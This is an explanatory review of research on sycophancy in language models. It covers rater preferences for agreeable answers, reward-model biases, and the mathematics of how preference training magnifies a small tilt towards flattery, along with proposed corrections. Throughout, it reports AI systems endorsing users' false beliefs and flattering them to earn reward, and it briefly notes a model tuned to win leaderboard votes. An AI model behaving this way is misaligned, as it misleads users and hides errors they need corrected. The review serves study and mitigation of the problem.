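Habits of politeness differ between people and between cultures. If one group of users thanks the model for 30% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and another for 3% and 1%, the first group thanks it for bad answers far more often than the second does for good ones. A reward model that can tell the groups apart may allow for this. But giving a good answer instead of a bad one still raises the chance of thanks by 10 percentage points in the first group and by only 2 in the second. Because the first group is more effusive, a policy trained to earn thanks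 gains five times as much from improving its answers to that group.

Research on these signals offers little evidence about how large such differences are. Jaques and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that their data and annotations came from online workers in the United States, and they call for a more diverse set before anyone deploys a system trained this way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured their classifier's accuracy only on English conversations because their annotators did not know the other languages.

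A user's good mood mostly adds random noise to the labels if the user was already in it before the conversation, but it adds systematic bias if the answer caused it, for example by telling the user they are right.

Users who react warmly do not necessarily want a warm assistant. Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. The model classified 84.5% as preferring serious, formal and professional answers, and only 4.9% as preferring casual, friendly and humorous ones. These preferences are inferred, and the users came to the service largely for tasks, but the results suggest that a policy trained to elicit cheerfulness could move away from what most such users ask for.

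### What complaints add

A complaint often includes information that thanks lacks. A user who runs the model's code and reports an error message has tested the answer instead of judging it by mood. A user who asked for a chart with labelled axes and didn't get the labels can say exactly what is missing. The complaint may be rude, but a developer can still use the information and ignore the tone.

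Jin and colleagues at Meta built a training method on this idea. They find messages in which the user tries again with feedback, have the model rewrite its earlier answer using that feedback, and then train it with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. The method does not use praise. The researchers list emotional tone and jailbreak attempts among the inputs that need careful handling, and to guard against harmful follow-ups they discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. If the reward model favours agreement, this filter will keep rewrites that give in to a mistaken user.

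They also tested the method on 10,000 mathematics solutions that people had marked as wrong. Simulated users pointed to the error, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but did not supply the right answer. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Every complaint in this test was justified, so the result shows the effect of accurate complaints. Real users sometimes object to correct answers, as the pasta user may well have done.

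Liu and colleagues got mixed results with real complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had led to complaints, once when given the complaint and once from scratch, and a reward model compared the two answers. For WildChat, the answer written with the complaint won 44% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 9% when it was given only the original request. An answer that meets a wish the user expressed later can score poorly as a response to the original request.

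The researchers then fine-tuned two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on such answers. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat data, where higher is better:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
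| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training with KTO, which uses only whether feedback was positive or negative, helped Mistral but barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. Vicuna was already a chat model, so it had less to gain from more conversations. Training on answers that used the content of the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench than training on new answers written without it. With LMSYS data, using the complaints did better than training on random requests only for Vicuna on MT-Bench.

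Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Much of the improvement in the last three rows also comes from GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than either of the models they trained. Jin and colleagues had the model rewrite its own answers, filtered the results, and report that user guidance helped. The content of complaints may therefore be most useful when no stronger model is available to supply better answers and someone checks the rewrites.

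Some newer methods learn from conversations as they happen. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) does this for personal agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It uses repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback to evaluate the agent's last action and to work out how to improve it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a praise-or-complaint label altogether. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer it is learning from. For conversation x, next message o and token yᵢ, the training signal is:

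Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more probable and tokens with a negative Aᵢ less probable. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so their Aᵢ is negative and training discourages them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it also improved on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and slightly lowered the mathematics and coding score.

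This method needs no filter for some irrelevant messages. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. Praise and pushback about the answer do change them. If a user insists on a false belief and the model tends to give in after reading the objection, training will teach it to give in before the user objects. The paper's main benchmarks do not test for this.

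The method can also adapt quickly. In a test with simulated users who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the trained model to its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users could exploit it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest that the prompt that shows the model the user's next message should also include principles for interpreting feedback.

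## Whether raters prefer flattering and agreeable answers

A rater's general good mood distorts comparisons between two answers less than it distorts thumbs ratings or thanks, but raters may still prefer the warmer or more agreeable answer. Most studies have found some preference of this kind, but its size depends heavily on who is rating and what the user has said.

### What predicts a rater's choice

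Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. To try to infer the raters' reasons from the answers, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite, funnier, or closer to the user's stated beliefs. GPT-4 could also call the two answers equal.

For each feature i, φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression then predicts the rater's choice:

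P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The weight αᵢ shows how much a feature matters when the two answers are equal on everything else. With a weight of 0.24, for example, an answer that is ahead on that feature alone would win 56% of the time. The regression was Bayesian, with a starting assumption that each weight was probably close to zero. Updating that assumption with the data gave a range of plausible values for each weight.

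The formula predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time on pairs that were not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest features, but raters also favoured truthful answers. Matching the user remained among the strongest features when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative manner sometimes mattered more.

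The result for matching the user combines two features, agreement with what the user stated and agreement with what the user implied, because the regression could not reliably separate their effects. This gives the combined result an advantage over those for individual features. It also includes agreement that isn't sycophantic, such as giving a vegetarian a meatless recipe or confirming a true belief. The regression therefore shows that raters reward agreement, but not that they reward it when the user is wrong.

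### Agreement with true and false claims

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines this distinction. One part covers human preference data, and the others cover the grading instructions given to AI judges and the user profiles that assistants read before answering.

The Meta researchers used a language model to grade the answers. It gave each claim a user made a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then scored each answer's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation), and flagged answers that should have challenged a claim but didn't. On 299 examples that three of the researchers had labelled, the model matched the majority 92% of the time.

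The researchers graded 41,783 interactions from three datasets. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request themselves. For Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the others.

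The main measure is a win–loss margin, the probability that the preferred answer is more agreeable than the rejected one minus the probability that it is less agreeable.

| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |

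Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these margins weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. However, the margins include ties, which bring them closer to zero without showing what raters prefer when one answer is more agreeable. Without ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Grading errors probably make the preference look weaker too. Two other language models agreed with the main grader on which answer was more agreeable, or that there was a tie, only 54% and 61% of the time, but all three found a positive margin in every dataset.

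The 59% figure for how often agreeable answers win is close to the 56% implied by the largest effects in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the regression holds other features constant, while the 59% figure may partly reflect agreeable answers also being clearer or more complete.

The Meta study adds a breakdown by the kind of claim the user made. These are some of the margins:

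| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |

In the first two rows, raters are right to prefer agreement. The fourth row is more worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. Raters for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured them. The paper reports only that each group contains more than 100 comparisons. If a group had just over 100, the margin of error would be 10 to 15 percentage points, so the Chatbot Arena result would still be clearly positive, but Community Alignment's −2.3%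 would be indistinguishable from zero.

The flags for unwarranted agreement provide a more direct test. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer was flagged in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer was flagged in 8.8%. Voters therefore chose the flagged answer in 55% of the pairs where just one was flagged, compared with 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, raters preferred unwarranted agreement almost as often as they preferred agreement in general. The paper understates this by emphasizing appropriate agreement.

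Raters also disliked answers that strongly challenged a valid claim. When only one of the two answers did this, raters chose it 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. So part of their apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

Raters who reward agreement mostly for good reasons can still produce data that trains a reward model to favor agreement itself. Suppose 90% of the users' claims in a dataset are true, and raters always choose the agreeing answer when the claim is true but choose at random when it is false. The rule "agree with the user" would then predict 95% of the labels. A reward model that can't easily tell true claims from false ones could do well by learning that rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility, but they examined the labels without training a model on them.

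### How the rating task affects the result

The differences between the datasets suggest that human raters' preference for agreement varies with the setting. A visitor to Chatbot Arena votes on answers to their own prompt and may simply pick the one they like. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its raters may have paid more attention to the values in an answer.

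The data can't separate the effects of the instructions, the people and the prompts, because no two groups rated the same pairs. Of the two datasets for which the paper charts the validity of claims, HH-RLHF has the larger share of valid ones, while Chatbot Arena has more invalid ones. Community Alignment has more conversations about morals and about how users see themselves. Language does not seem to explain its small margin, which was +0.7% among English conversations. Its raters were not consistently wary of agreement either. Those in the United States favoured more agreeable answers to invalid factual claims by 10.1 percentage points, but disfavoured them by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. Three of the paper's researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest margin.

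Voters' preference for agreeable answers also varied with the user's tone. The grader rated how open each user was to disagreement, partly from emotional cues and conversational tone. Users with low openness were defensive, emotionally charged or looking for validation. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favor of the more agreeable answer to a valid claim was +21.8% when openness was low and +13.4% when it was high. When a very open user made an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5%, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The voter is normally the person who wrote the prompt, so a defensive tone may indicate what that person wants to hear.

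Higher stakes did not reliably make raters more careful. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8% in low-stakes conversations to 16.3% in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. The paper recommends that developers recruit more representative raters, check the mix of claims in a dataset, and reweight it before training.

### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

Raters who prefer a wrong answer do not always want agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. The easiest level included "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

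In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with the user. To make it persuasive, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The other answer corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They had not stated the beliefs themselves, so a desire to hear that they were right probably does not explain most of their errors. Like the paid rater in the pasta example, they could be misled because they did not know the subject.

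The reward model used to train Claude 2 also sometimes scored agreeing answers above corrections. At the hardest level, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction for 45% of the misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time across all levels. That result is probably due largely to the missing explanation, because a bare correction was compared with the best of thousands of attempts at persuasion.

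### Separating tone from substance in votes

An assistant's tone can be warm or cold whether or not it agrees with the user, so raters' preference for a warm tone needs its own test. Comparing how often raters choose warm and neutral models would not be enough, because the warm models might also be better in other ways.

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model a strength, β. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, added the style of the answers to this regression. In simplified form:

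P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length or number of bullet lists, and each γ measures how much that difference affects votes. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the first writes very cheerful answers 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, with the rest neutral. If a cheerful answer beats an equally good neutral one in 64% of votes, the first model will win about 58% of their contests. When both answers have the same tone, each model wins half the time, so the regression can attribute the first model's lead to tone and give the two models equal strengths. If the first model were always cheerful and the second always neutral, the regression could not separate tone from quality using their contests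 alone, and the estimate of γ would have to come from other models whose tone varied.

In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. A Gemini model, instructed to ignore the user's message, classified the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Positive tone had a strong effect on votes, even when the regression left out the formatting features. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

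Meta had customised its experimental Llama model to win people's approval. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model's fall suggests that its style accounted for part of its success.

The raw win rates show a preference for expressive answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. Arena suggests that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness. Neutral answers lost on average to every tone except mildly negative.

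These results seem to conflict with Jin and colleagues' inference that most WildChat users prefer serious, professional answers. Both can be true if people enjoy expressive answers when comparing chatbots but want professional ones when working.

Tone may still be correlated with quality. If models write more enthusiastically when a task has gone well, voters will favour enthusiastic answers because those answers are better, and γ will overstate the effect of tone. Adjusting for tone would then remove some real quality from the scores. Arena's earlier work on style gives the similar example of a worked explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. Arena proposed randomised trials to settle such questions.

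### Personal advice

Kindness and flattery are hardest to tell apart in personal advice, where a good answer often acknowledges the person's feelings. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues measured social sycophancy, their term for excessive validation of the image that users want to have of themselves. They found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three existing datasets and compared the preferred answers with the others.

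The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language. They did not differ significantly from the other answers in how often they accepted the user's framing or in how indirect their suggested actions were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small. The raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than acceptance of the user's account. That is a milder problem than rewarding falsehoods, although a sample of this size could have missed a small preference for accepting the framing.

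Such datasets don't show how people respond when an assistant takes their side in a real dispute. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which appeared in *Science* in 2026. In one experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and gave a second version non-sycophantic instructions.

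Participants could steer the conversation however they liked, so the experiment was closer to ordinary use than a choice between two prepared answers. In their summary of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships, which gives developers a reason to keep providing it. A high rating from such a user would be sincere, but it would not show that the advice was good for them or fair to the other person.

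### Whether reward models share people's preferences

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models copy, exaggerate or depart from raters' preferences about five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

To test sycophancy, the researchers wrote 100 prompts that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each prompt to be more agreeable, then rewrote that version to remove the agreement. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any general effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer won.

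The study measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the answer with more of the feature being tested, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated if it prefers agreeable answers as often as they do, but in different pairs.

Across all five features, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. All four models were trained on the same preference dataset, and a sample of it showed some of the same tendencies. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

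People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The general-purpose language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make this bias worse.

The human judgements on sycophancy are also a weak standard for evaluating reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Agreement on sycophancy averaged 74.1%, about the same as the 75% expected if each rater had chosen by tossing a coin. The raters may have had different tastes, or the rewrites may have been too similar for them to have a clear preference. In either case, a reward model that often disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong.

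To repair the reward models, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial examples designed to break the link between a feature and approval. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and then trained the reward model to keep preferring the original chosen answer. They made 500 such examples for sycophancy. The table shows the effect for each feature, in percentage points.

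| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Nearly all the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but there were so few pairs that the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of almost 19.

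Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already preferred agreeable answers less often than people did. Added agreement also counted as a defect in the training examples, regardless of what the user had said. That approach makes sense for vagueness, which rarely improves an answer, but agreement is sometimes correct. A reward model trained on these examples could penalise an assistant for correctly telling users they are right.

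## How a small tilt in the labels becomes a large change in the model

Most measured preferences for agreeable answers are small, often within ten percentage points of an even split. A trained model can still become much more flattering than its raters' choices suggest. One-sided errors can reverse the ranking of two answers in the labels, and training then magnifies any preference in the labels.

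### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose careful raters would choose the curt, correct reply about pasta over the warm, false one 70% of the time. Now suppose a share e of the labels comes out wrong, whichever reply should have won. If p is the correct reply's true win rate, its recorded win rate is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, 70% becomes 62%. The correct reply is still preferred more often, as it would be for any e below one half. The noise mainly increases the amount of data needed, since establishing the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about three times as many comparisons. A developer who knows e can recover the original rate, since (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7, and some training losses include a correction of this kind.

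An error rate of 20% is plausible. Two raters who each made independent errors at that rate would disagree 32% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier projects with disagreement rates of 23% and 37%, although some of that disagreement was probably about taste.

One-sided errors behave differently because they can reverse the ranking. Suppose careful raters would choose the correct reply 60% of the time, but in a quarter of those cases they choose the false reply because it is more charming, and they never make the opposite error. The correct reply's win rate falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, so the false reply now leads. With 100 comparisons, the correct reply would still have about a 13% chance of winning a majority. With 1,000, that chance is below one in a thousand, so collecting more data makes the developer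 more confident in the wrong ranking. Adding random noise at e = 0.2 would raise the 45% to 47%, still leaving the false reply ahead.

More generally, suppose the correct answer should win a share p of comparisons, and raters switch to the flattering answer in a share t of those. The flattering answer then wins most comparisons once t exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six when p = 60% and 44% when p = 90%. One-sided errors therefore do the most damage on hard questions, where the correct answer has only a narrow lead.

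### How training magnifies a preference

A policy that simply copied its raters would give each kind of answer as often as they chose it. Preference training instead looks for the policy with the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the starting model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues find the best policy by rewriting this expression. Apart from a constant, it equals −β times the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution:

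π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so they add up to one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has the same optimum, as *FestDPO* (2026) also states.

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one by 54% to 46%, which is close to the tilt towards unwarranted agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(54/46) = 0.16. If every flattering answer scores 0.16 higher than every blunt one, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.16/β). The table shows the result for a model that flatters 20% of the time before training and for one that flatters 1% of the time.

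| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share after training, from 20% | Share after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.97 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 24.7 | 86% | 20% |

The multiplier is the raters' odds, 54/46, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is about 1.17 to the tenth power, or roughly 5, so a preference that looks negligible in the labels can dominate the model. The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from 20% to 55% raises the average reward by 0.057 and adds only 0.030 in penalty, so the training objective still increases.

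*RLVF* (2024), which trains models on verbal feedback, gives an example in which the formula can reproduce a target without exaggerating it. When the reward is the log ratio of the desired policy's probability for an answer to the original policy's, β = 1 recovers the desired policy exactly, and a smaller β overshoots it.

Xiao and colleagues describe an extreme case they call preference collapse. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and the policy maximises reward with no penalty, it gives that answer every time. A penalty makes the change less abrupt, but at β = 0.01 a model that starts out giving both answers equally often would still end up giving the majority's choice 98% of the time. This happens even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly.

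As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that the best policy gives each answer as often as the reward model prefers it. In tests on two open models, a practical version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. This approach suits questions of taste, where a minority deserves to be represented, but it would not remove a bias towards flattery. If people prefer the flattering answer 54–46, the matched policy would flatter 54% of the time, whatever the starting model did. On a factual question, the 46% who chose the blunt answer may have been right.

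Developers have a reason to choose a small β. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models and found that lowering it generally improved scores on the AlpacaEval2 test until the penalty became too weak. AlpacaEval2 relies on an AI judge, and some AI judges have favored answers that agree with the user, so a β chosen this way may score well partly because of that bias.

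The figures in the table are upper-end illustrations, because they depend on several assumptions:

- The reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and those preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula.
- Training reaches the optimum. In practice developers often stop earlier, and a model with finite capacity may be unable to represent the best policy.
- Flattery is the only thing that affects the score. Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, and other rewards may favour the blunt answer.
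- The gap is the same for every prompt.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same value can constrain the model tightly in one training run and loosely in another.

### When optimisation increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* removes the assumption that all flattering answers score the same. Shapira and colleagues consider a prompt that conveys a false belief. Let p₁ be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief, and p₀ the share that don't. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over those two groups. (Their paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) At the optimum, training changes the share of endorsing answers by:

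p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p₁m₁ + p₀m₀

In the flattery example, m₁ is 4.97 and m₀ is 1, which gives a rise of 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.97 / 1.79 = 0.35, from 20% to 55%. More generally, training makes any measurable behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers.

If the starting model never endorses the belief, p₁ is zero and nothing changes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when a model is confident in its knowledge, regardless of what the user believes. That seems too optimistic when β is small, because the model that starts at 1% in the table reaches 20% at β = 0.05.

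The exponential also gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, score 3. Endorsements score higher on average, 1 to 0.3, and at β = 2 training makes them more common. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, the few excellent corrections outweigh the rest and endorsements become rarer. Conversely, a few very charming false answers with the highest scores can make endorsements more common even if corrections score higher on average. A developer who checks only average scores could therefore get the direction of the change wrong when optimisation is strong. Shapira and colleagues prove that average scores do determine the direction when optimisation is weak.

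They then trace the average scores back to the labels. For each pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one, P is the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer. The average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all these pairings measures the raters' tilt. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap between the reward model's scores for endorsing and correcting answers equals this tilt. They prove this for unlimited data, so the bias isn't caused by having too few labels.

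The tilt differs from the overall win rate. Suppose endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairings and only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because those endorsements are absurd. They win 54% overall, as in the flattery example, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Overall win rates in human preference data, such as those Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, therefore do not reliably predict what a reward model will learn.

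When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the raters exactly, the theorem guarantees an average gap in favour of endorsement only if the tilt is large compared with the fitting error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the guarantee for a tilt as small as 0.16 requires the fitted probabilities to be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true ones on average. The gap may well exist with a worse fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

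Balancing a dataset politically would not remove this tilt, because the tilt favours whatever view the user holds. A rater may reward one answer for agreeing with a climate sceptic and another for agreeing with a climate activist. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, they conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they have not tested this.

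### Tests with reward models

The theory leaves open how often reward models favour endorsing a false belief. Shapira and colleagues measured this on factual questions to which they added a user's opinion. The user either suggested an answer while admitting to being unsure, or disputed the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

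On most prompts, the reward models scored corrective answers higher on average, but on roughly 30–40% they scored supportive answers higher. That share was similar for all three reward models, so size did not seem to help, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

Not all of the prompts test false beliefs. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the assistant's favourite colour. The instructions may also have changed the answers' style. In the paper's example, the supportive reply opens with "you're basically right", while the accurate one opens with a correction. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging or assertive manner, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A warm false answer that scores well is a problem for a developer either way, but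 the remedy depends on whether the warmth or the agreement raised the score.

The researchers tested whether these scores predict behaviour by using best-of-N sampling on a different model, which had been fine-tuned on examples but not on preferences. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the others.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so even a tiny gap can matter. If flattering answers make up 20% of the candidates and always score slightly higher than the rest, the selected answer is flattering whenever at least one candidate is. That happens 59% of the time with 4 candidates and 97% with 16. In practice, other differences between answers usually outweigh a gap that small.

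Shapira and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a version trained further by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because it comes from one existing pair of models, not from a training run designed to isolate the effect of the reward.

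Flattery can still increase overall even when most prompts favour correction. Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward favours flattery by 0.16 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.16 on the rest. At β = 1, the overall share of flattery falls slightly, to 19%. At β = 0.1 it rises to about 23%, and at β = 0.05 to 31%. A share that starts at 20% has much further to rise than to fall, so strong optimisation adds more flattery on the first group of prompts than it removes on the second. Opposite shifts on different prompts may also help explain why best-of-N selection had little overall effect on disempowering replies in the test by Sharma, McCain and colleagues.

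### A penalty for unwarranted agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse while changing as little else as possible. Among all the policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. They prove that there is only one, and that ordinary training reaches it if the developer changes the reward on prompts with a false belief:

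corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

As before, A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest sufficient penalty is λ = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example λ is 0.16, which equals the reward gap, and the share of flattering answers stays at 20%. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training can still reduce sycophancy. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that enforces the limit on average.

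The correction only prevents preference training from making the model endorse false beliefs more often, so a model that endorsed them 20% of the time beforehand may still do so afterwards. The correction also needs a program that can detect whether an answer endorses the user's belief, and some way to know that the belief is false. A model can endorse a belief indirectly, through what it mentions, and training against an imperfect detector rewards endorsements that the detector misses. If the system wrongly marks a true belief as false, the penalty discourages the model from agreeing with a user who is right.

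Shapira and colleagues derived the correction mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Those experiments support penalising agreement in general, but nobody has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one.

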